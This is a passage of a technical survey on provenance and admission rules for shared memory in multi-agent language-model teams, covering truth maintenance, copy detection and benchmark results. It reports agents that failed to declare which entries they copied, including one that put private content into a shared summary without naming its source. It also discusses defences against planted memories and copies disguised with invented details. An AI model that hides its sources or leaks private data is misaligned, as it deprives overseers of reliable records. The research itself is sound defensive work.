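To catch this, the system can trace a proposed parent's ancestry before accepting the link, and reject the link if the ancestry includes the entry being edited. A simpler method is never to edit entries. The system saves A's revision as entry 6, with entries 1 and 2 as parents and the forum post as its root source. A merged record also becomes a new entry, with the entries it combines as parents. Every link then points to an older entry, so no chain of links can return to its starting point.

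### Truth maintenance systems

Researchers solved much of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s for programs that reason with symbols. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a module that records the reasons for a program's beliefs and revises the beliefs when the reasons change. According to *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), the module began as a master's thesis at MIT and worked separately from the program that did the reasoning.

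de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, gives a short sketch of how Doyle's system works. Each belief is either "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed), and has one or more justifications. A justification lists other beliefs that must be in and, optionally, some that must be out. For example, "cap the job at 500" might require "the limit is 500" to be in and "the provider has announced a lower limit" to be out. If an agent adds such an announcement, the system stops believing that it should cap the job at 500.

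Doyle's system also rejects circular support. If entries 1 and 2 are each other's only justification, marking both as "in" would satisfy both justifications. To prevent this, the system accepts a set of beliefs only if it can order them so that each rests on earlier ones. Neither entry can come first, so the system marks both as "out". According to the lecture notes *Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, after a change the system collects every belief the change might affect, looks for a valid non-circular justification for each, and marks a belief as "out" if it finds none.

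This removes unsupported beliefs, but it doesn't show how well supported the remaining beliefs are. A belief with five valid justifications is labelled "in", just like a belief with one.

De Kleer's own version also labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it follows from. Here P is the assumption that the forum post is right, T that E's test is right, and J that the job's specification is right.

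| Belief | Sets of assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| The limit is 500 requests a minute | {P}, {T} |
| The job needs 10,000 requests | {J} |
| The job will take at least 20 minutes | {P, J}, {T, J} |

To build a label, the system takes one set from each belief used in a justification and merges them. It does this for every combination, then discards any set that leads to a contradiction or contains another set. The restatements by B, C and D only produce {P} again, so the label for the limit stays the same however many agents repeat the claim.

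The labels also show how an entry depends on its root sources, which a plain root set leaves out. The root sources of the 20-minute estimate are the forum post, the test and the specification. Its label shows that the estimate needs the specification and either the forum post or the test. If the forum post is wrong, the test and the specification still support the estimate.

The labels don't measure the strength of evidence. If a belief follows from P alone and also from P and Q together, the system keeps only {P}, even if Q added some support. The number of possible sets of assumptions doubles with each new assumption. This growth shouldn't matter much for short factual notes, but it could for long plans.

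Both systems rely on the reasoning program to report every inference it makes. A language model doesn't produce a reliable list of what each sentence is based on, so the memory system has to identify an entry's parents some other way.

### Asking the agent or reading the log

The system can ask the agent to declare which entries each claim is based on. Li and colleagues did this in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, but Qwen's agents declared no shared entry for any of their 78 claims in the core configurations. Across the four model families, the share of false entries that a later claim named as its basis ranged from 1% for Qwen to 82% for Llama. Differences this large reflect the models' reporting habits as much as how often they copied.

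Even Llama's agents wrote 666 claims that contained the false value without naming any document or shared entry. Claude's agents wrote 67 such claims.

Comparing Claude agents that could read the store with those that couldn't gives a rough estimate of how often they declared their use of shared entries. Agents with read access made about 370 more claims, but they declared a shared entry as the basis for only 189 claims. If all the extra claims came from reading the store, the agents declared about half of the connections.

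Several of the same researchers found a similar problem with GPT-5.5. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that uses declared parents to keep private information out of shared entries. In one group of tests, the agent copied private content into a shared summary without declaring its source, so the system had no declared source to check.

Another option is to have a model extract the connections afterwards. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes a system in which a model does this from the dialogue but is given only part of the store, so it can't link an entry to a parent it wasn't given. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) also uses a model to extract the dependencies in a conversation. Its method then finds every recorded claim that depends on a withdrawn premise, but it can't find a dependency the model missed.

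A retrieval log doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or attention, but it lists everything the agent read, including entries the agent never used. E had read entries 1 to 4 before it ran its test. The log would record all four as parents of entry 5, although the test would have given the same result if E had never seen them.

How much this matters depends on whether the system counts distinct root sources or counts groups of entries that share any root source. The table shows both counts for the five entries.

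| Record of ancestry | Distinct root sources | Groups of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 2 | 2 |
| Declared, but C and D name no parents, and each unknown origin counts as a new source | 4 | 4 |
| Declared, with the same gaps, but unknown origins don't count | 2 | 2 |
| Logged, with everything E read treated as a parent | 2 | 1 |
| Logged, and D had also opened a pricing page that doesn't mention the limit | 3 | 1 |

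If the system treats each entry with no declared origin as a new source, it will again mistake repetition for corroboration. Such entries should therefore add nothing to the count until somebody traces them. This will sometimes leave real evidence out of the count, but the system can still show those entries to readers. Logs can make the count too high or too low, because an irrelevant page can look like an extra source and E's test can be grouped with the restatements.

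Keeping both records is safest. The declared parents are a minimum, and the log gives a maximum, provided the log covers everything in the agent's prompt, including messages from other agents and notes from earlier sessions. If an agent declares a parent it never read, the system can reject the declaration. If an agent read an entry without declaring it, the system can save that entry as a possible parent and compare the two texts later. When both records give the same count, the uncertainty about parents doesn't affect the count. When the counts differ for an important claim, rechecking the sources is probably worth the time.

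### Withdrawing everything that came from a bad source

The same links let a system find the entries derived from a source that turns out to be wrong. Suppose the forum poster admits misreading the test results. Withdrawing entry 1 alone would leave three restatements in the store, and old copies can keep ranking first in searches after a correction. The system has to follow the links forward from entry 1 and withdraw entries 2, 3 and 4 too. Entry 5 stays because it came from the live test.

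MemTX does this automatically, and treats each descendant according to its type:

- It revokes ordinary claims.
- It sets summaries, user profiles and shared copies aside, so that an agent can rebuild them from the sources that remain.
- It marks reversible actions, such as B's cap on the batch job, for correction.
- It logs actions that nobody can undo, such as an email already sent.

Li and colleagues checked about 5.5 million possible states of a small version of the system and found none in which a claim stayed active after the system had withdrawn one of its recorded ancestors. Their checking had earlier revealed a bug in which cancelling a write failed to withdraw its descendants, which suggests that this step is easy to get wrong.

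In the researchers' 90 test cases, MemTX carried out all the required withdrawals with four of five models and scored 0.96 with the weakest. Systems without a repair step scored 0.833 (75 out of 90). The suite has six groups of 15 cases, so these systems probably failed all 15 withdrawal cases and passed the rest because there was nothing to withdraw. Revoking every descendant the same way scored as well as treating them by type, but it lost the record of which actions needed correcting. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the scores show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often a real team would need it.

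MemTX is stricter than the older systems in one respect. If a claim has both entry 1 and entry 5 as parents, withdrawing entry 1 revokes the claim even if E's test is enough to support it. Doyle's system would keep the claim if the test were a separate justification. A builder who uses MemTX's rule should therefore recheck revoked claims against their surviving parents. The rule also makes it risky to take parents from the log. If the log had listed the restatements as parents of entry 5, withdrawing the forum post would also have revoked entry 5, the team's best evidence.

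An outdated claim should be treated less severely than a mistaken one. If the limit really was 500 until the provider cut it, entry 1 still correctly answers a question about last month. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep such entries but mark them as superseded. They label claims that depend on a superseded entry as needing checking, and keep decisions based on those claims available mainly for questions about the past.

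In a test with 300 questions, removing this step raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also supplied the correct links themselves. A system that relied on agents to declare their own links would miss some descendants, because, as the MemTX researchers point out, a repair can't follow a link that nobody recorded.

### What the records cannot prove

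An agent can wrongly declare where an entry came from, by mistake or on purpose. The log can show that the agent never opened a document it cites, but not whether it used a document it did open. D might open the provider's documentation, overlook the section on limits, copy the figure from A's entry and cite the documentation, which the log would show D had opened.

Sources recorded as separate may also be connected in ways the records don't show. A tutorial that gives the limit as 500 may have copied the forum post, or both may rely on the same outdated page, but the store would still list two sources. If a correct record traces two entries to the same source, that is good evidence that they are not independent. Tracing them to different sources is much weaker evidence that they are.

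As Bara points out, a full record of derivations can show that a report came only from reports the reader already has. But it doesn't provide the correlation between errors, which the effective-number formula requires.

A model's training data is also missing from the records. If an agent stores a remembered figure that has no source document or parent entry, the system should mark its origin as unknown. Recording the model's name and version at least lets a reader see which entries might share errors from training.

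Even a perfect record of copying doesn't show whether a source is right. In one part of the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, Li and colleagues tested a rule that required two independent sources to admit a claim. They gave the rule the true ancestry of every document, which no real system would have. It rejected every claim whose second source was a copy, reworded or not. When the second source was independent, the rule admitted the claim in 90% of configurations where the claim was true and 95% where it was false.

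## Detecting shared origin when it was not recorded

Older entries in a store often have no declared parents and no surviving log of what their writers had read. A builder has to work out which entries share a source from the text alone, or from the text together with the writers' names and the times of writing if those are available.

### Why identical reports can deserve different conclusions

Suppose two entries give the request limit as 500, each is right 70% of the time, and the odds beforehand were even. The probability that the limit is 500 is 0.70 if one entry is a copy of the other and 0.845 if they are independent. Bara proves that no rule that uses only what the entries report can give the right answer in both cases.

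The reports are identical in the two cases, so the rule has to give the same answer in both. The right answers are 0.145 apart, so an answer halfway between them is wrong by 0.072 in each case, and any other answer is wrong by more in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the average error is still at least 0.072 in one of the cases. With four agreeing entries, as in E's search results, the right answers are 0.70 and 0.967, and the unavoidable error grows to 0.13.

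Knowing how common copying is makes the estimate correct only on average over many pairs. If half of all such pairs were copies, Bayes' rule would give a probability of 0.753 when two reports agree on 500. That would be about 0.05 too high for every copied pair and 0.09 too low for every independent one.

Copied reports sometimes differ from independent ones, so a detector can look for those differences. Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of a common origin, but it isn't a reliable test in every case. A clue's value depends on how often it appears in copied reports compared with independent ones.

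### Shared mistakes

A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources may agree because they are both right, but they rarely make the same mistake. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses shared mistakes to test for copying between databases.

Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, each question has ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers and finds the rest itself. If the sources are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. They give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.004.

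If one source copies the other, both may give the same wrong answer because the copier copied a mistake (0.8 × 0.2) or because it worked independently and made the same mistake by chance (0.2 × 0.004). The total probability is 0.1608. The same calculation for a right answer gives 0.768.

| What the two sources give | If independent | If one copies the other | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
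| The same right answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

The ratios multiply across claims. One shared mistake raises the odds of copying as much as about 20 shared right answers, and one disagreement divides those odds by five.

The test needs many claims from each source because shared mistakes are uncommon even among copiers. In this example, a copier that shares five claims with its source would share no mistakes 42% of the time. With 20 claims, that falls to 3%.

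It also requires knowing which answers are wrong. If nobody knows whether a shared answer is right, the match is only 1.4 times as likely under copying as without it. E doesn't know the correct request limit, so two entries that both give 500 are very weak evidence that one came from the other.

Dong and colleagues' program makes an initial estimate of which sources depend on one another, discounts the likely copies and picks the best-supported answer to each question. It then uses those answers to re-estimate the copying, and repeats these steps until the answers stop changing. In an example with five sources, two shared only right answers and three shared several wrong ones. The estimated probability that the accurate pair was dependent fell from 0.87 in the first round to 0.18 in the second, while the probabilities for the other three stayed high.

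The program has to discount copies from the first round. Otherwise, a source with many copies can win the vote, and the program will treat its mistakes as correct answers. This could easily happen in E's store, where four entries repeat a claim and one corrects it.

Dong and colleagues tried the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books. Of about 385,000 pairs of stores, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common, and the program flagged 508 of those as likely to be dependent. They couldn't check that number directly because nobody had recorded which stores copied. They did check the chosen author lists against the covers of 100 books. Simple voting got 71% right, discounting copies got 83%, and a fuller version that also used each store's accuracy and the similarity between lists got 89%.

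### When shared mistakes mislead

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method becomes ineffective when sources copy from an accurate one, because they share few mistakes. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with lists of state capitals. When two sources agreed on four capitals, three of them wrong, the probability that they were independent fell from 80% to 0.004%. For two other sources that agreed on four correct capitals, it fell only to 79%. The method would therefore miss many of the copies that make a reader overconfident in a true claim.

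The method can also miss sources that copy only part of their data. In one simulation, falsifiers tried to replace one right answer with a wrong one in a pool of 25 other sources. When all but one of the falsifiers copied the rest of their data from the remaining one, even 1,000 of them failed. When they copied only half of that data and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. An agent that copies one figure but otherwise reports its own work could also escape detection. The method looks for a general pattern of copying between two sources, but judging corroboration in a shared memory requires knowing where each entry came from.

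A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying when the sources are language models, because they often make the same mistakes without copying. On one of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues studied, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In the worked example, the likelihood ratio for a shared mistake drops from 40 to about 7 if independent mistakes match 60% of the time instead of 10%.

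This confusion does limited harm when counting evidence, since agents that make the same mistakes aren't independent even if neither copied the other. It matters more when a source turns out to be wrong, because withdrawing the forum post should remove the entries that came from it, but not an entry by another agent that just runs on the same model.

Checking for contradictions can sometimes reveal shared mistakes even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake, because one of the claims must be false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. It can't detect the rest, where both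 models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. It also doesn't show whether a shared mistake came from copying.

### Similar wording and shared ancestry

A simpler method is to group entries with similar meanings. Bara tested how well this recovers the number of sources, again using memos about invented companies. For each of 200 companies, four reports came either from one memo or from four separate memos. A program then replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, making the four explanations either similar or different. The program never read the original explanation or the revenue estimate, and it left the estimate unchanged.

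A clustering rule turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It grouped explanations whose embeddings were close enough and counted each group as one source. A perfect rule would find three more groups when the reports came from four memos instead of one, and the same number of groups when only the wording changed.

| Change | Extra groups a perfect rule would find | Extra groups found, on average |
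|---|---|---|
| Four memos instead of one | 3 | 0.040 |
| Dissimilar instead of similar wording | 0 | 1.425 |

The effect of changing the number of memos was small enough to be due to chance. No other similarity threshold would have solved the problem. Bara tried every threshold that could change the grouping and measured how often each one merged similarly worded reports from separate memos and how often it split differently worded reports from one memo. At every threshold, at least one of these error rates was 84.6% or higher.

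The test was deliberately hard because the stock text contained nothing from the memos, so the rule had almost no chance of recovering how many memos there were. The experiment shows that wording alone can badly mislead such a rule, but not how often it would in practice. Ordinary reports tend to keep names, figures and phrases from their sources, which gives a detector more evidence.

### Copies in real news

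*Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested a text detector on 200,000 English news articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. The detector split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It linked two articles from different outlets if an estimated 60% or more of the pair's distinct runs appeared in both.

It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and the partners of many copies were missing. The researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs:

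| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same news-agency story | 52 |
| Two outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Licensed content from another publisher | 22 |
| The same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| Detector error | 27 |

All 27 incorrect matches came from standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Ignoring lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%, but also removed seven correct ones. An AI assistant first labelled which matches were correct, but two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs without seeing its labels and agreed on whether the dependence was real in every pair. A shared memory has its own standard text, such as a template for every status note, which a detector would also need to ignore.

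To find out what the detector missed, the researchers tested it on altered copies of 200 articles. When they edited the copies as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text, the detector caught 92%. It caught none of the copies that language models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had paraphrased.

Agents usually restate entries in their own words, so this kind of detector would miss many of their copies. The notes by A, B, C and D about the request limit have no five-word sequence in common.

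### Looking for new names and numbers

A rewritten report usually keeps the original's names, dates and figures, while a reporter who investigates separately tends to find some new ones. The researchers measured what share of the names, dates, amounts and quotations in a later report did not appear in the earlier one. If fewer than 40% were new, they treated the later report as a copy.

The test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 81% of Llama 3.2's and 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two researchers had both judged to be independent reports of the same event. When phi4 added invented names and figures to make its rewrites look independent, the test still caught 74%.

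The test did much worse on articles that journalists had based on the same source, such as an agency story or press release. It caught only 11 of 63 pairs, or 17%, because journalists often add names and figures of their own. A stricter requirement for new information would catch more, but it would also flag more independent reports:

| Share of new items needed to avoid a flag | phi4's rewrites caught | Rewrites with invented details caught | Journalists' same-source articles caught | Independent reports wrongly flagged |
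|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 15% | 6% | 0% |
| 30% | 76% | 47% | 11% | 0% |
| 40% | 91% | 74% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 95% | 86% | 30% | 5% |

General measures of similarity did about as well on the rewrites as the named-entity test. The named-entity test rated a phi4 rewrite as more likely to be a copy than an independent report 98% of the time. A standard comparison of word frequencies also scored 98%, and the best embedding model scored 97%.

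For the journalists' articles, five-word runs gave the best ranking, at 90%, because some articles kept long passages from the source. But the researchers had selected only pairs that shared fewer than 20% of their runs, far below the detector's usual threshold. A threshold low enough to catch these pairs might also produce more false matches.

The named-entity test is less reliable on short entries. If E runs its own test of the service but writes only "The service allows 500 requests a minute", the entry contains nothing that A's entry doesn't, so the named-entity test would label it a copy even though it is independent evidence. If E also gave the date of its test and the rate at which the service refused requests, its entry would look different from A's. Builders should therefore run such tests on the full reports behind the entries, and keep those reports when an agent condenses them.

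The test also ignores what a report says about the names it contains. It can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", so a detector should check whether two reports agree before treating one as a restatement of the other.

### What removing copies does to a judge

The researchers then used the detectors to filter evidence for a judge, a model that decided which claims another model should learn. They inserted invented claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. The judge received either all reports of a claim, up to ten, or only the earliest report from each detected group of copies. The table shows the share of claims the judge accepted.

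| Type of claim | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by model rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two sources that colluded | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

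The result for reprints is too favorable because the researchers had used the same text detector to find those groups of reprints. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. With the text detector alone, phi4 still accepted 67% of the false claims that rewrites had spread, so the improvement came from the named-entity test.

Filtering reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points and Llama 3.2's by 10. Both models tend to treat copies as confirmation, and Llama 3.2 had probably accepted some true claims, as well as false ones, because they were repeated. Losing those true claims is a drawback, although the copies never justified the extra confidence.

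In an earlier simulation with four judges and the text detector's measured error rates, filtering cut the acceptance of copied false claims by 10 to 24 points. It also lowered each judge's acceptance of true claims, but by no more than 4.2 points on average. Filtering helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least because that model often accepted claims backed by a single report. Neither the simulation nor the later test shows how well filtering would work on claims that occur naturally in the news, because the simulation was artificial and the judge in the later test was given only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name.

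Colluding sources escaped detection because they agreed on a false claim without copying each other's articles, so comparing their text could not reveal the collusion.

A detector that misses few copies can still let false corroboration through. If it misses each of ten copies independently with probability 9%, at least one gets through 61% of the time, and the reader then sees what look like two sources. When phi4 rewrote each of 20 articles ten times, the misses tended to cluster in the same articles. The named-entity test missed 6% of the rewrites, but at least one rewrite got through for only 15% of the articles, compared with the 46% expected from independent misses. With invented details, at least one rewrite got through for half of the articles. Twenty articles and one rewriting model are too few to rely on this pattern elsewhere.

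### Choosing a signal

The best signal depends on how much text the store has kept and how the copies were made.

| Case | Useful signal | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entries copied whole or lightly edited | Shared runs of words | Rewording hides copies, and standard text looks like copying |
| Long reports reworded by a model | Few new names, dates or figures | Invented details hide copies, and short independent reports look like copies |
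| Sources with many claims about the same facts | Shared mistakes | Copies of accurate sources look independent, and models that err alike look like copiers |
| Articles that people based on one source | Credits, ownership, timing and long shared passages | Writers may omit credits and reword the passages |

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* recommends that future detectors use credits, ownership and timing, but does not test them. Timing should be especially useful in a shared memory, because an entry can't be a copy of something written later. A partial log of reads would further narrow down the possible sources.

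Human reviewers may not be able to settle the doubtful cases. In a study by Qi and colleagues, two reviewers examined 133 proposed memories from coding agents and classified how the evidence behind each one was connected. They agreed on only 56.4% of the memories. The two researchers who classified news pairs agreed on 84 of 100, perhaps because news articles carry credits and datelines that agents' records lack.

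A match is also much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Suppose half of all pairs like the journalists' articles share a source. If the named-entity test flags a pair, the probability of a shared source rises from 50% to about 95%, though this figure rests on a single false alarm in 100. If the test doesn't flag the pair, the probability falls only to 45%. For plain rewrites by phi4, it would fall to about 8%, but a builder rarely knows in advance which kind of copy a store contains.

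A detected match is therefore a good reason to count two entries as one source, at least when the texts are long enough to compare, but failing to find a match does little to show that the entries are independent. E's live test should count separately because there is a record of the test itself, and it would still count separately if E had described the result in exactly the same words as A.

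## Deciding which claims may enter shared memory

Once a system has merged the copies, it has a rough count of the sources that support a proposed claim. An admission policy is the rule it uses to decide whether that support is enough to store the claim.

### Four choices and two errors

In the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, Li and colleagues let a policy do one of four things with each proposed claim:

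- admit it to the shared store
- ask for more evidence
- keep it private
- abstain, for example because the sources contradict one another

Only admission changed the store, so the other three choices had the same effect in the benchmark. In a real system they would differ, since a request for evidence could lead an agent to check the provider's documentation. The benchmark doesn't show how often such a request would settle the matter.

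A system can also leave part of the decision until it is about to reuse a claim. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) tests models at that point, when they can treat the claim as lasting, use it once, check it against an outside source or ask the user. A model can check the request limit against an outside source, but it has to ask the user what an ambiguous instruction meant.

A policy can wrongly admit a false claim or wrongly refuse a true one. Refusing every claim keeps out the false ones but also loses the true ones. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), switching off an assistant's memory ended the misleading answers, but the assistant then used its user's preferences only 2% of the time.

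Two rates describe an admission policy: the share of proposed false claims it admits and the share of proposed true claims it admits. If they are equal, the policy does no better than admitting claims at random. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) instead measures the share of stored claims that are false, which also depends on the share of proposed claims that are false. For example, if a policy admits 10% of false claims and 50% of true ones, 17% of stored claims will be false when half of all proposals are false, but only 2% will be when a tenth of proposals are false.

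### Five policies on live teams

The policies in the benchmark received the claim, the text and type of the documents it cited, the entries already in the store, and any parents the agent had declared. They didn't receive the read log or the true ancestry.

| Policy | When it admits a claim |
|---|---|
| Admit everything | Always |
| Majority vote | At least one cited document supports the claim and nothing in view contradicts it |
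| Two independent sources | At least two supporting documents remain after the policy merges near-duplicates |
| Model as judge | A language model, the same one the agents run on, chooses to admit it |
| Source-type gate | A recent document of an official type, such as a public register, supports the claim and nothing contradicts it |

The next table gives the percentage of false claims each policy admitted, followed by the percentage of true ones.

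| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Majority vote | 100 / 96 | 65 / 46 | 11 / 10 | 67 / 53 |
| Model as judge | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 32 / 32 | 47 / 44 |
| Two independent sources | 31 / 13 | 26 / 12 | 12 / 5 | 25 / 11 |
| Source-type gate | 16 / 48 | 15 / 46 | 14 / 13 | 12 / 35 |

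Only the source-type gate admitted true claims much more often than false ones, but not with Llama's agents. Requiring two independent sources kept out most false claims, but an even larger share of true ones. The judges varied in strictness, but none was noticeably better at telling true claims from false ones. That isn't surprising, because the facts were invented and false claims came with supporting documents just as true ones did.

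These rates can make a policy look safer than it is. With Llama's agents, the majority vote refused 89% of false claims, most of them restatements that cited nothing. But it usually admitted one version of each falsehood, which is enough to mislead a reader. The table below therefore counts the answers readers gave from the store in 100 configurations. The published rates imply that 60 of these had a true answer to find. Each cell gives the number of false answers, then the number of true ones.

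| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 45 / 39 | 32 / 46 | 47 / 41 | 44 / 44 |
| Majority vote | 45 / 39 | 34 / 37 | 45 / 46 | 41 / 37 |
| Model as judge | 45 / 39 | 33 / 41 | 22 / 47 | 19 / 24 |
| Two independent sources | 18 / 10 | 11 / 10 | 14 / 10 | 14 / 10 |
| Source-type gate | 9 / 38 | 6 / 35 | 7 / 39 | 6 / 36 |

Li and colleagues report that readers gave a false answer in 6% to 9% of configurations under the gate, compared with 22% to 47% under the other policies that still let readers answer. When Claude judged its own team's claims, the rate was slightly below that range, at 19%, but readers found only 24 of the 60 true answers.

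Claude was similarly cautious on a separate set of 400 fixed test cases built from public fact-checking data. It wrongly admitted 8% of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 23% to 29% for the three smaller judges. But it chose the right action least often of the four judges, 41% of the time, because it kept so many claims private. Simple classifiers trained on similar cases chose correctly about 65% of the time, and the best fixed rule did so 37% of the time. The classifiers needed all the evidence in a case at once, so they did not run on the live teams.

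### Why two sources were so rarely available

The two-source rule admitted no claims in the 60 core configurations. The true claims it admitted all came from 10 configurations in which one agent received two independent documents supporting a true claim. The false claims it admitted all came from 20 configurations in which one agent received a false document and a reworded copy of it. The rule's higher admission rate for false claims than for true ones therefore depends partly on how many configurations of each kind the researchers included.

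Some of the core configurations contained independent corroboration, but a second agent held it. The rule probably missed this corroboration because it judged each claim only by the documents its writer cited. The same would happen with the request limit if A proposed the figure from the forum post and E proposed it from a live test, since neither claim would cite both sources. A better version of the rule could keep A's claim private and count its source together with E's when E's claim arrived, but the benchmark didn't test this.

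### What the true ancestry would fix

Li and colleagues then varied the second document and tried three ways of recognising a copy. The ordinary rule counted near-duplicate text as a copy. The second counted two documents as copies if each implied the other, according to a language model trained for that task. The third used the documents' true ancestry. The table shows how often, in percent, each version admitted a false claim and then a true one. It covers only Qwen and Claude, and each figure is based on 20 configurations.

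| Second document | Near-duplicate text | Each implies the other | True ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Reworded copy | 75 / 100 | 10 / 15 | 0 / 0 |
| Independent document | 90 / 100 | 95 / 95 | 95 / 90 |

With the true ancestry, false admissions based on reworded copies fell from 75% to zero, which is the most that better records could achieve here. The admission rate for true claims supported only by a document and its copy also fell from 100% to zero. The rule correctly counted one source for each of these claims, but a team that requires two will lose every true fact that only one source reports. Knowing the ancestry didn't help when a second source was independent but wrong.

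The implication-based version came close to the true ancestry without any records. It may have worked because the independent documents contained information that the copies didn't. Like the named-entity test, it could misclassify a very short report of E's test as a copy.

### When the source label is wrong

The gate does not check for copies, so its protection depends on how documents are labelled. When the researchers labelled reworded copies of false documents as ordinary web text, the gate admitted none of them in 40 runs. When they labelled such copies as register documents, it admitted 35 false claims in 40 runs, and readers gave the false answer in 28.

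Those 28 are all the false answers in the gate's row of the table above. The gate's rate is low, at 6% to 9%, because the researchers put a misleading label in only ten of every 100 configurations. If no label had been misleading, the gate would have produced no false answers in this benchmark. If every false claim had carried an official label, it would have done little better than admitting everything.

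A correctly labeled source can still be wrong. When an independent register document supported a false claim, the gate admitted the claim in 95% of configurations. The gate also admitted no claims in scenarios without an official document, so readers in those scenarios found none of the true answers.

A builder who uses such a gate should have the retrieval tool assign the type, based on where it fetched the document. If the agent or the document supplies the type, a tutorial that copied the forum post could pass as official documentation. The builder also has to decide how to treat direct observations. A gate that accepts only official documents would exclude E's live test, even though that test is better evidence than the forum post.

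### Removing duplicates and checking consistency

The researchers also tested parts of two existing systems in the benchmark. One was Mem0, which served as the store and used its own write process to decide whether to merge each admitted claim into an existing entry. It merged 5% of admitted claims with Qwen, 39% with Claude, 67% with Gemma and 86% with Llama. Readers still gave false answers in 32% to 51% of configurations, about the same as the 32% to 47% without Mem0. Mem0 had mostly merged false claims into false entries it already held, and the one remaining entry was enough to mislead readers. Deduplication could still help where copies of a false claim crowd out a correction.

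Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer a defence against planted memories, *A-MemGuard*, which compares the reasoning that follows from several related memories and looks for anomalies. In the benchmark, its consistency check was given each claim, the documents the claim cited and the five most similar entries, and it admitted the claim if every check passed.

The check refused none of the false claims from Qwen's and Claude's agents, 1% of those from Gemma's and 18% of those from Llama's. With Claude, it kept about half of all claims private, including a third of the true ones but none of the false ones. The false claims agreed with the documents they cited, so the check found nothing wrong with them. A check like this may catch an entry that contradicts its evidence, but not one that accurately repeats a bad source.

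### Measuring how an entry changes searches

Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EQUIMEM*, avoid votes and model judges altogether. Their method, EquiMem, is for teams that debate a question over several rounds and share a memory. It measures how a proposed entry would change what the other agents find. In a store that agents search by meaning, it works like this:

1. Count the stored entries close in meaning to the new one. A higher count than usual lowers the entry's detection score.
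2. Pick one pending search at random from each of the other agents and run it with and without the new entry. The more the results change, the lower the alignment score.
3. Multiply the two scores and take the square root.
4. Admit the entry if the result is at least the median of recently admitted entries, and use the result as a weight in later searches.

In one example, an agent claimed that Alice works in San Francisco. Its only basis was that many technology companies are there. The new entry would have displaced "Alice moved to Boston in March", which another agent's search had returned first. EquiMem refused the entry because its scores of 0.61 and 0.26 combined to 0.40, below the threshold of 0.51.

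A correct update could fail in the same way. If Alice had since moved to San Francisco, an entry about her move would also displace the old one. In E's store, a correction from the provider's documentation would land among four similar entries and push some of them down, which would probably lower both scores. The threshold adds to the problem because, after a warm-up period, every admitted entry must score at least the current median, so the median can't fall unless the system later lowers stored entries' scores.

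EquiMem also fails when most agents share an error. In another example, the model tended to associate a new job with New York, and four of the five other agents were searching for Alice's job there. The false entry matched their searches, scored 0.70, above the 0.55 threshold, and entered the store. Meng and colleagues suggest mixing models, but different models often make the same mistakes.

When the store is nearly empty, EquiMem has nothing to compare a new entry with, so a false entry can get a perfect score. This gap is serious because in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark the first false entry nearly always arrived in the first two rounds.

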